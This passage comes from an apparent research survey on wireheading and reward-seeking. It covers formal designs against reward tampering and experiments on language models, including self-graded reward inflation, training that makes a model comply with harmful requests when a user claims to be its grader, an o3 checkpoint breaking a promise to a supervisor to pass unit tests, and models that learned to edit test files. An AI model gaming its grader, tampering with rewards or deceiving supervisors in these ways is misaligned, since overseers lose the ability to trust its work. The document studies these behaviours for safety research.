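An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information. The can robot could tape a picture of a full bin to its camera, and its reward code would still run as designed. Several designs try to remove the reason to do this by making the goal refer to the cans themselves. The agent then has to identify the cans in its own model of the world.

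### Computing utility from a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard gets the idea from thinking about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it by his mental model of the house rather than by what he currently sees. Watching a film changes his observations, but he doesn't revise his beliefs about the dogs because he knows films are make-believe.

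Formally, the agent chooses the single program *q* that best explains its history *h*, with a preference for short programs. It then averages over everything that might be going on inside that program:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here *z* is a possible history of the program's internal variables. Suppose the can robot can't see its bin, but its model assigns probability 0.9 to the bin holding three cans and 0.1 to it holding two. If each can is worth 1, the utility is 2.9. Putting a photograph of ten cans in front of the lens doesn't change the utility, provided the model represents the photograph as a photograph.

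Hibbard's main example is a world with three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a delusion box. With accurate observations, it can always work out the hidden variable, which copies the value that a visible one had a step earlier. If it overwrote them, it would miss the random changes, and its guesses would gradually become no better than chance. The agent declines the box because its utility per step would fall from 1 towards 0.5.

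In a second example, the agent has to predict a visible variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If it always used the box, it would average 0.5.

Both examples reward the agent for knowing something, so, as expected, it favors clear observations. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to watch. It would have no reason to use the box either, since its utility doesn't depend on what it sees. He argues by example and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

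A harder problem is that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can't name the model's variables. Hibbard proposes that they instead write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", with photographs and a description of John Smith. An algorithm then looks for matching structures in the learned model. It may find none or several, and the match may change as the agent keeps learning. Hibbard thinks the approach should still work for agents in the physical world, because their designers know enough about it to write good specifications.

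In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) grants that the design needs an accurate model, but points out that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply about factual mistakes, but it doesn't help when a model predicts everything correctly and still contains nothing the algorithm can match to "John Smith".

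### Tampering with what the reward function reads

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same problem for agents that have a separate reward function. The function takes observations as input, and its designers assume that these are related in a certain way to whatever matters for the task. An agent tampers with the input if it changes this relation beyond the range that the designers intended. A robot can turn its head without tampering, even though this changes what its camera shows, but a self-driving car tampers if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

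In a grid of rocks and diamonds, this version of the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Visiting a certain tile lets it add a fake diamond to its view. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If the agent needs the same view to find its way, it has some reason to keep it clear, but that reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate view.

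One remedy is to make the reward function depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, it could give reward only if the agent moves one step up, one step to the right and then stops, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. Collecting fake diamonds would bring no reward, because it takes other moves. A reward function like this exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But designers who knew that policy could program it directly, and a more useful function would have to detect success however the agent achieved it.

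The other remedy, which follows Hibbard's suggestion, computes reward from the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses to predict what it will observe next. The agent in the grid can later remove the fake diamonds and see the real tiles again, so it predicts better if its beliefs keep track of the real diamonds. A reward function that interprets these beliefs correctly can then reward only real diamonds.

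However, a belief state is a list of numbers, and two models may use the same numbers differently. Suppose the can robot's belief state is (0.9, 0.1), where the first number is its probability that the bin is full and the second its probability that the bin is empty. The reward equals the first number. Further training then produces a model that lists the two probabilities in the opposite order. The robot now gets a reward of 0.1 when it is 90% sure the bin is full, and it could get 0.9 by emptying the bin. Its reward has reversed, although neither the office nor the reward function has changed.

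As with changes to the reward function, an agent that foresees this may have a reason to resist, by keeping its old model or changing the reward function to match the new one. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence its future model, as long as its reward function is fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions. Its designers can retrain it freely, but it will then pursue whatever the old reward function rates highly when applied to its new beliefs.

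Even without retraining, the reward function may misread what the agent truly believes in some belief states. The agent could earn reward by getting into one of those states, without needing to fool its camera.

### Reward as evidence about a utility function

Designers may be unable to write a utility function over states if the goal is vague, like making people happy, or if the agent represents states inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have the agent learn the function from its rewards. A person or program called the principal observes the state *s* and gives it an inner reward according to the true utility function *u\**. The agent receives only what comes through its sensor:

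$$\check r=u^*(s),\qquad r=d_s(\check r)$$

The function *d*, the agent's self-delusion, works like the delusion box's function but is part of the state. *d* leaves the inner reward *ř* unchanged if the sensor is intact, and always returns 1 if the agent has jammed the sensor at 1.

An agent that treats the reward it receives as evidence about *u\** still has an incentive to tamper. After receiving reward *r* in state *s*, it keeps only the candidate utility functions that assign *r* to *s*, so its estimate of the state's utility is *r*. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

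They illustrate this with a chess agent that considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to a neutral position. The first, which has probability 2/3, assigns −1 to losing, and the second assigns 1. If the agent loses and jams its sensor at 1, the sensor reading rules out the first function, so the agent expects a utility of 1. It therefore prefers losing and tampering to a neutral position.

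Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions by comparing two of its beliefs. *B* is its probability for the reward it will actually receive in a state. *C* is its probability for the reward that the true utility function would give there, based on its prior over the candidates. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state that might result:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

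If the chess agent loses with a jammed sensor, it is certain to receive a 1, so *B* is 1. But only the less likely function would give a 1 for losing, so *C* is 1/3 and the constraint forbids the action. With an intact sensor, both are 1/3. The value of every permitted action reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

which contains no reward term. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

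The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think you are to have milk, but seeing milk should. The constraint rules out the equivalent of opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The result depends on three assumptions. *B* and *C* must agree whenever the sensor is intact, the agent must have at least one permitted action, and the sensor must stay intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Even within these limits, the constraint allows some tampering. For example, if every candidate function assigns 0 to a state, a sensor jammed at 0 satisfies the constraint, although the agent gains nothing by jamming it.

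Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with five situations, four sensor conditions and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an intact sensor. Its prior over utility functions came from its reward predictions in two states known to be free of delusion.

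This design is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent which part of a state describes its sensor. But one candidate utility function might be "utility is whatever the sensor reports". Everitt and Hutter point out that this function fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not it has tampered, and that an agent guided by it would have an incentive to tamper. The function resembles the proximal hypothesis of Cohen and colleagues, except that it describes what is valuable and not just what the agent will receive. Designers could try to give it a very low prior, but to be sure of excluding it, they would still need to know which part of the state describes the sensor.

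### Judging a state from elsewhere

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies how well any agent can do when the reward it observes may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows everything about its environment.

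If the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world that looks identical but has the opposite true rewards. With invented numbers for the house robot:

| Where the robot stays | Observed reward | True reward in one world | True reward in its mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
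| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The robot's observations are the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both. Wherever it stays, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. It might suspect the shower because the reward there is so high, but it could equally suspect the kitchen.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem on its own. The paper constructs environments in which at most two states are corrupt, most states have a high true reward and the agent can stay in any state. An agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent comes to prefer the observed reward that seems the best sign of a high true reward, but that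 observed reward may come from a corrupt state.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so it has no other report to check the faulty sensor against. As in the earlier two-state case, it helps if the robot can get reports from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. Suppose at most *q* states give corrupt reports and the robot can reach every state. It can then learn all the true rewards if, for each state, it can get a report from a state known to be safe or reports from more than 2*q* different states. If *q* is 2, five reports are enough because at least three of them are correct. Once the robot has learned the true rewards, its average regret falls to zero in the long run.

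The paper suggests that stories could provide such reports, since an agent can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere. People could also evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in the lab. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because the agent mostly learns about states close to its current one. In one constructed case, an agent always misperceives the person's action in a certain state, concludes that the person wants to be there, and stays permanently. No observation from any other state could correct the mistake.

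An agent without extra reports can reduce the damage by choosing at random. A quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If the agent can stay where it likes and high true rewards are common enough, a suitable threshold guarantees an average regret of at most

$$1-\bigl(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\,\bigr)^2,$$

where |*S*| is the number of states. With one corrupt state in a thousand, this is about 0.06. An agent that always chose the highest observed reward might instead spend all its time in the corrupt state.

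### When the agent can change the judges

Collecting more reports doesn't help if the agent can change what people think. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) addresses this case for an agent that learns a model of itself and its environment. The agent calculates the value of its past actions in hindsight and learns to predict the value of its next one, because it can't calculate what it would do with more computing power than it has. Its model can then include the fact that better hardware tends to lead to better results.

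In Hibbard's design, simulated people supply these values by rating what happened. To stop the agent from making people easier to please, the definition compares two ratings of the same events, one by people as they were before an action and one by people as they are later. Suppose the agent hands out a drug. If people beforehand would have rated the resulting events at 0.4 and people on the drug rate them at 0.9, the action has raised the ratings by 0.5, so the definition sets its value to 0. The strictest version allows no such rise at any later time, while looser versions use the average or the trend.

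The agent has to generalise from past actions that received a 0 to future ones that would deserve a 0. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will always generalise correctly, and expects designers to rely on statistical confidence instead. The rule also doesn't distinguish drugging people from teaching them to enjoy music, since both could raise their ratings of the same events.

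### Capturing the channel or depending on a model

These designs suggest a tradeoff. A goal defined on the agent's inputs, like AIXI's, can be specified without a model of the world, but the agent can satisfy it by taking control of its reward channel. Defining the goal over the world removes the direct reason to do that, but the goal then has to be located in a learned model, which a better model may later replace.

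There are exceptions in both directions. The reward function that rewards three particular moves in the grid needs no map and gives no reward for covering the camera, but it avoids both problems because its designers have already solved the task. A goal defined on the world can also have both problems. If the matching algorithm picks the variable that represents the camera's picture instead of the one that represents whether the bin is full, the robot has an incentive to tape up a photograph even though its utility function is model-based.

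In value reinforcement learning, the candidate utility functions assign values to the states of a particular model. Rewards keep arriving after the model changes, but if the new model has different states, the agent can use those rewards to relearn its goal only with new candidates and a new prior that agrees with the new reward predictions. Designers could perhaps derive that prior from a few undeluded states, as in the simulation, if they could recognise those states in the new model. Everitt and Hutter list ontology identification among the problems they leave open.

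The results on corrupted rewards seem to need only a set of states and a limit on how many are corrupt, but that limit depends on how the model divides up the world. Suppose the house robot has 1,000 states and only the shower is corrupt. If it adopts a finer model that treats the shower at 500 different water temperatures as 500 states, then 500 of its 1,499 states are corrupt. The guaranteed limit on a quantilising agent's regret rises from about 0.06 to about 0.82, even if the guarantee's other conditions still hold, although the bathroom is no more dangerous than before. Majority voting has a similar weakness, because the robot must recognise that all five reports are about the same state.

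None of these designs avoids both drawbacks on a task that the designers can't already solve. The closest is probably an agent with belief-based rewards that ignores future changes to its model. It has little reason to fool its camera and no reason to resist a better model, but each time the model changes, someone has to check that the reward function still reads the agent's beliefs correctly. For a large neural network, that requires working out what the new model's internal numbers represent.

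## Whether trained models aim at reward: the argument and the experiments

The agents in the formal models have explicitly defined goals. AIXI's formula adds up rewards, and the can robot with belief-based rewards has a function that scores its beliefs. Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model's weights but doesn't give it such a formula, so researchers have to infer from the training process or from experiments what the model pursues, if anything.

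### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an agent trained on reward will probably not aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward to a completed task when it can have only one. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

Turner's argument starts from the fact that reward in policy-gradient training makes some of the agent's recent behaviour more likely. Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network processes the trash, the can and the route between them, and the resulting update strengthens whatever processing led the robot to put the trash in. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant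 that any agent would want.

Now suppose the robot learns that the button causes the updates and considers pressing it. It can correctly predict that pressing the button would make it press more often in future. That is a reason to press only if the robot wants to be updated, and its past updates strengthened putting trash away, not seeking updates. If it has come to care about trash going into cans, it may even have a reason not to press, because it can foresee that a version of itself devoted to the button would leave the trash on the floor. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasoned the same way about changing its utility function. Turner expects agents to acquire goals tied to something that usually accompanies reward before they could acquire reward itself as a goal, and he expects these earlier goals to keep them from pressing the button.

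Turner describes one way reward could become the goal. If a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the update strengthens that thought too. So the outcome depends largely on whether the agent is already thinking about reward when rewarded. Turner sees no special reason to expect this early in training. He replies that if the robot works in a blue room, we might equally ask why it doesn't learn to put trash away for the sake of a blue wall.

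The comparison is more convincing for a robot whose network starts from random weights than for a language model. Before its first reward, a language model has read about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites. It can therefore reason about what a grader will reward early enough for training to strengthen that reasoning, whereas there is no comparable early reasoning about a blue wall to strengthen. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when training begins with a pretrained language model.

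In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a learned model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question, reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner discusses one possible example, value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes each state's value back to its neighbours. After enough passes, a huge reward on the other side of the world determines what the agent does here. He answers that real agents don't explore thoroughly enough to guarantee this, because trying every action would soon kill them. This answer is weaker against the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, which can use a world model to predict the results of actions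 it hasn't tried. But many language models do learn by policy gradients, so Turner's argument still needs an answer for those methods.

### The reply from selection

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a different way of predicting motives, the behavioral selection model. They treat an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, such as motives, habits and ways of reasoning. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that training reinforces. A motive that tracks reward should gain influence, because it directs the AI toward whatever earns reward in the task at hand.

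A simple calculation shows how the selection could work. Suppose that on some task the model reasons about its grader with probability *p* and then earns *a* on average. Otherwise it relies on habits specific to the task and earns *b*. If a single weight *θ* sets *p* through the usual S-shaped curve, the average reward and the push that training gives to *θ* are

$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(a-b).$$

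With *p* = 0.02, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, the push is only about 0.004. But the same reasoning may also help on 500 other tasks, and if what the model learns about graders on one task carries over to the rest, the pushes add up. By contrast, a habit of checking the year when sorting invoices gets stronger only on tasks with dates in them.

The formula also shows why reward-tracking need not become dominant. As the habits improve, *b* approaches *a* and the push toward reward-tracking disappears, whatever *p* is by then. If reasoning about graders makes answers longer and training penalizes length, *a* could even fall below *b*. A model with several hundred narrow habits can get as much reward as one that reasons about its grader every time. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore count such a collection of motives, along with reward-seeking, among the outcomes that fit training well.

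Turner anticipated the argument that training selects for agents that seek reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. He also pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. This example shows that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. It is weaker evidence about how likely language models are to aim at reward, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at.

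### What would tell them apart

All these candidates earn the same reward in training, so high scores can't distinguish them, and cheating can't on its own either. If a model makes its invoice function print the four answers that the test script expects, it may want reward, want the tests to pass, or have a habit of writing whatever satisfies a test. Its written reasoning can help, but "this should score well" might just mean "this does the task", or the model might want the score as a means to something else.

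In 2024 Anthropic published a controlled study, led by Carson Denison, of whether milder specification gaming could develop into reward tampering. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents that attacked an outside company during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored.

A better test changes what the model believes about its reward and keeps the task the same. A model that aims at reward should switch to whatever it now believes earns reward, while a narrow habit should persist because it doesn't depend on that belief.

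Researchers can also intervene on the network itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a system card in which Anthropic reports finding a representation of graders inside its model Claude Fable 5. Pushing the network's activity away from this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So the model was using the representation, but perhaps only to work out what the task required.

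### Training a model on its own grades

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when a model's grade for its own work becomes its reward. The paper first proves that an optimal agent would inflate its grades, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses the delusion box. If inflating always brings a reward of 1 and honest work at most 0.8, the agent earns at least 0.2 less reward for each honest step.

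The experiment used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored the summaries by how much they overlapped with a reference summary. Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples under three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model only did the task, and an external score set its reward.
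- In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the external score still set its reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, its own grade was its reward.

When Llama's own grade set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The paper measures grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. When the grade set the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. When the grade had no effect on reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries but near zero or negative on the other two tasks. So more than half the inflation on summaries may be ordinary overconfidence. Some of the rest probably reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades.

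Mistral also inflated its grades but got about 75% of the arithmetic right. The paper takes this to mean that a model can both learn a task and exploit its grade.

These results fit Turner's account at least as well as they fit the proof. The prompts in the honest and selfgrade conditions were the same, so a model couldn't tell from its prompt whether its grade counted. Only the updates differed, making high grades more likely in one condition but not the other. A model could learn to write "1" this way without any idea that the number was its reward. The experiment shows that letting a model write its own reward is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model wanted that reward.

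### A user who claims to be a grader

In an experiment from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the prompt includes a user who introduces himself as John, one of the people who grade the model during training. He says he gives low scores to cautious or partial answers, asks the model to keep the conversation secret, and then makes a request that may be harmful.

The model was gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Before the experiment, it gave no harmful answers to a standard set of 313 harmful requests, with or without John's introduction. Khursheed and colleagues then trained it for 150 steps, rewarding full answers to other harmful requests only when the introduction came first. By the end, it gave harmful answers to 96% of the 313 requests with the introduction and to fewer than 1% without it. Before 94% of these harmful answers, its reasoning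 treated the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. Before 22%, its reasoning noted that the conversation might be a test.

The starting rate of zero is the most relevant result for what models aim at by default. Telling this model what a grader preferred was not enough to make it answer, though its training to refuse may have been stronger than any tendency to please graders. The later rate of 96% came from the researchers' training. Training also increased harmful answers when graders weren't mentioned. When the researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps.

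The trained response carried over to a paraphrase that avoided John's exact words and, to a lesser extent, to introductions in which the user denied being a grader. The model had therefore learned to respond to more than a specific phrase, but had not learned to respond only when a grader is present. This was a single training run, added to a paper mainly about other questions.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

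Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, come closest to running the test that the argument calls for. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that checks the model's behaviour in use. The definition covers models that seek approval either for its own sake or for some further purpose.

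The experiments teach models the grader's preferences through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. The documents describe what people or programs reward but never show an AI acting on that information, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The preferences could have been stated in the prompt instead, but capable models tend to recognise this as a test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

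An early version of the experiment failed because it gave the model beliefs about only one authority. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey EU law, so it adopted the style. A model might likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

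The final version sets two authorities against each other. The researchers train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers some feature *f* and, for instance, users prefer its opposite. They train another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often *f* appears. If *R* is that rate, the result is the log-odds gap:

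$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants } f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{other authority wants } f),\qquad \operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Log-odds account for how little room a rate near 0% or 100% has to move. A change from 50% to 90% is 40 percentage points and 2.2 in log-odds, while a change from 90% to 99% is 9 points and 2.4 in log-odds.

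The features are Python style choices that don't make a program better or worse at its task. A model can build a list in one line, called a comprehension, or with a loop, put text in single or double quotes, and handle errors quietly or let the program stop. The authorities are the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which serves as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. Each combination of authority and preference has about 4,600 documents, matched in length and tone, and each copy of the model trains on about 9,200.

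### Checking the method on known cases

To test whether the method could identify what a model aims at, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. For each version, they asked the model to act for the chosen authority in settings where the three authorities disagreed, and kept the cases where it did. They then rewrote the model's reasoning in those cases so that pleasing this authority looked like its own aim, and trained it on the results.

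On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the documents said that the grader, not users, preferred them. On three other sets of tasks, the method still worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly.

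Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model and not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, the training to please users had worked least well, and earlier versions tended to fall back on OpenAI's rule that company policy outranks user requests. They also note that the gaps had moved towards users compared with the original model. These explanations are plausible, but if a model trained to please users can still score as favouring the grader, a small positive gap isn't good evidence that a model prefers graders to users. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is more informative than whether it is positive or negative.

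The known cases may also be easier to detect than real ones. The researchers acknowledge that a small amount of training probably gives a model surface habits rather than deep preferences, so success here doesn't guarantee that the method would detect a motive that grew over a long training run.

### Four stages of an o3 training run

The main study used four checkpoints, which are versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run. The training focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies, covering every pair of authorities, every feature and both directions. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

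The gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The researchers estimated the probability of a real increase at 1.000, to three decimal places, for each of these gaps. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

The contrast matters because later checkpoints might simply be better at absorbing documents. Better absorption should also widen the gaps between other authorities, at least where the model already had a clear preference. If it had little preference between users and leadership, that gap would stay close to zero. Højmark and colleagues also examined explanations such as longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to recall the documents, and found none that adequately accounted for the rise.

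The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on a task involving a broken promise. It was smaller on ordinary coding exercises and on tasks built around ethical dilemmas, and for some pairs on those tasks it was uncertain or slightly reversed. The researchers don't know why. Models may seek reward less in those settings, or the tasks may not lead them to recall the documents.

The broken-promise task also tested a behavior with higher stakes than the use of quotation marks. To get the access it needs for a coding job, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. One set of documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that the leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership demands. The table shows how often the model broke its promise,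 with log-odds calculated from the rounded rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. It broke the promise less often after reading that the grader rewards honesty. A natural explanation is that the model already assumed its grader cared about finished tasks, and behaved honestly once it believed otherwise. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model gave up, and broke the promise.

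The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered its rate well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. The fine-tuning therefore did more than change a belief about the grader, although this effect would have applied to both copies of the model. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly on unrelated tasks. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small early and large late.

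These results all come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell within 4 points of each other. But the five samples of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so rates from fully separate samples would probably vary more.

### Models that learned to cheat

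The selection argument does not settle whether a model that learns to cheat develops a general interest in its grader or only learns a set of tricks. Redwood Research supplied two models that could help answer this question, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It had trained both on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files.

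Højmark and colleagues used the same documents with the original models and the cheating ones. The figures below are the average shift towards the style the grader preferred, either comprehensions or loops, on short programming tasks that gave no opportunity for this kind of cheating.

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

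The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a habit of editing tests would not explain a preference for one way of building a list. So at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than tricks like editing tests. Results on most of the other tasks and features were in the same direction, although Kimi's results on the broken-promise task were weak or negative and very uncertain. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

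The figures for Kimi may be small because it gives less weight to its grader, or because the documents concern OpenAI's grader and leadership and Kimi comes from another company. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

There is also some evidence for narrower learning. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where it could cheat, and its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding problems. The rate rose only slightly on a set of bug-fixing tasks and on a set of mostly non-coding tasks with scoring rules that a model can game. This doesn't contradict the result for gpt-oss-120b, because a model can respond more to beliefs about graders without cheating more everywhere. But it suggests that learning one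 kind of cheating may affect behavior on some tasks much more than on others. A model could well have both a general tendency to respond to graders and many habits specific to certain tasks.

### Whether "grader" means the same to the model

The method works only if the documents' word "grader" matches something in the model's own representation of its situation. The documents describe an automated OpenAI program that scores code during reinforcement learning. A model might instead have learned to satisfy "the hidden tests", or some pattern of its own that has no English name. In that case the documents could teach the model a new concept called the grader without affecting what it actually tries to satisfy.

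Højmark and colleagues think that the match is good for the grader, users and developers, since any capable model has reason to represent who scores it, who talks to it and who trains it. They are less certain in their list of limitations, where they write that it is unclear how closely the concepts must match, and that a severe mismatch could produce behaviour changes that are only noise. Larger models tend to have more general representations, which might make matching easier, but more reinforcement learning might reshape a model's concepts into ones that ordinary documents can't express well. They regard this as an empirical question and treat their results as some evidence that the concepts did match.

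That inference is reasonable for the large effects, because noise wouldn't consistently favour the grader across different features or grow as training progressed. But a mismatch can hide reward-seeking more easily than it can create a false appearance of it. If a model cared only about something the documents didn't describe, it would ignore them, and its gap would be about zero.

A partial match could also affect the trend. Suppose the early o3 checkpoint already aimed for high scores but represented only vaguely what produced them, while the late one clearly represented an automated grader. The same documents would then have a larger effect on the late checkpoint because it represented the grader better, even if it aimed for high scores no more strongly. This would still count as an increase in reward-seeking under the researchers' definition, which includes how far the model represents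 its grader.

The method may also stop working on more capable models, which might recognize a belief as implanted and hide how they would otherwise act on it.

### Which link the models follow

In the style experiments, the program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark, so the task outcome can't explain why a model switches. The late o3 checkpoints and the cheating gpt-oss-120b responded to what they believed the grader preferred, even when users or the leadership preferred the opposite. So part of what they follow lies at the point where something evaluates the work, or later in the reward channel. Other influences might still be stronger, since the experiments compared only four authorities. A model might give more weight to one that they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

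The results don't distinguish between the links that come after the evaluation. In the documents, the grader prefers single quotes and therefore gives them higher scores. A model would write single quotes whether it cared about the grader's approval, the stored score, the size of the update or the update's influence on later models. Mallen's different kinds of fitness-seeker would therefore behave alike in the experiment, as would a model that just has a habit of doing what graders like.

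The transcripts offer a hint, since the late checkpoint wrote about whether the grader would pass its work and didn't mention its weights. The o3 checkpoints also opened grading scripts or searched for information about the grader in up to a third of attempts on some tests. But reading the script would help a model with almost any of these aims, so it doesn't show which one the model has. It also doesn't show what the model would do if it could overwrite the score.

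The same method could in principle put two links in conflict instead of two authorities. One set of documents might say that the grader prefers single quotes but that a known bug reverses its scores before training uses them. Another set would say the same about double quotes. A model that aimed at the grader's approval would follow the grader's preference, and one that aimed at a high number in the training program's memory would do the opposite. None of these experiments included such a test. It would also depend even more heavily on the model's concepts. A model that had never distinguished the grader's verdict from the number used in training might not consistently aim at one over the other, and the documents might teach it the distinction they were meant to test.

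## Whether a reward-seeker meets an ontological crisis of its own

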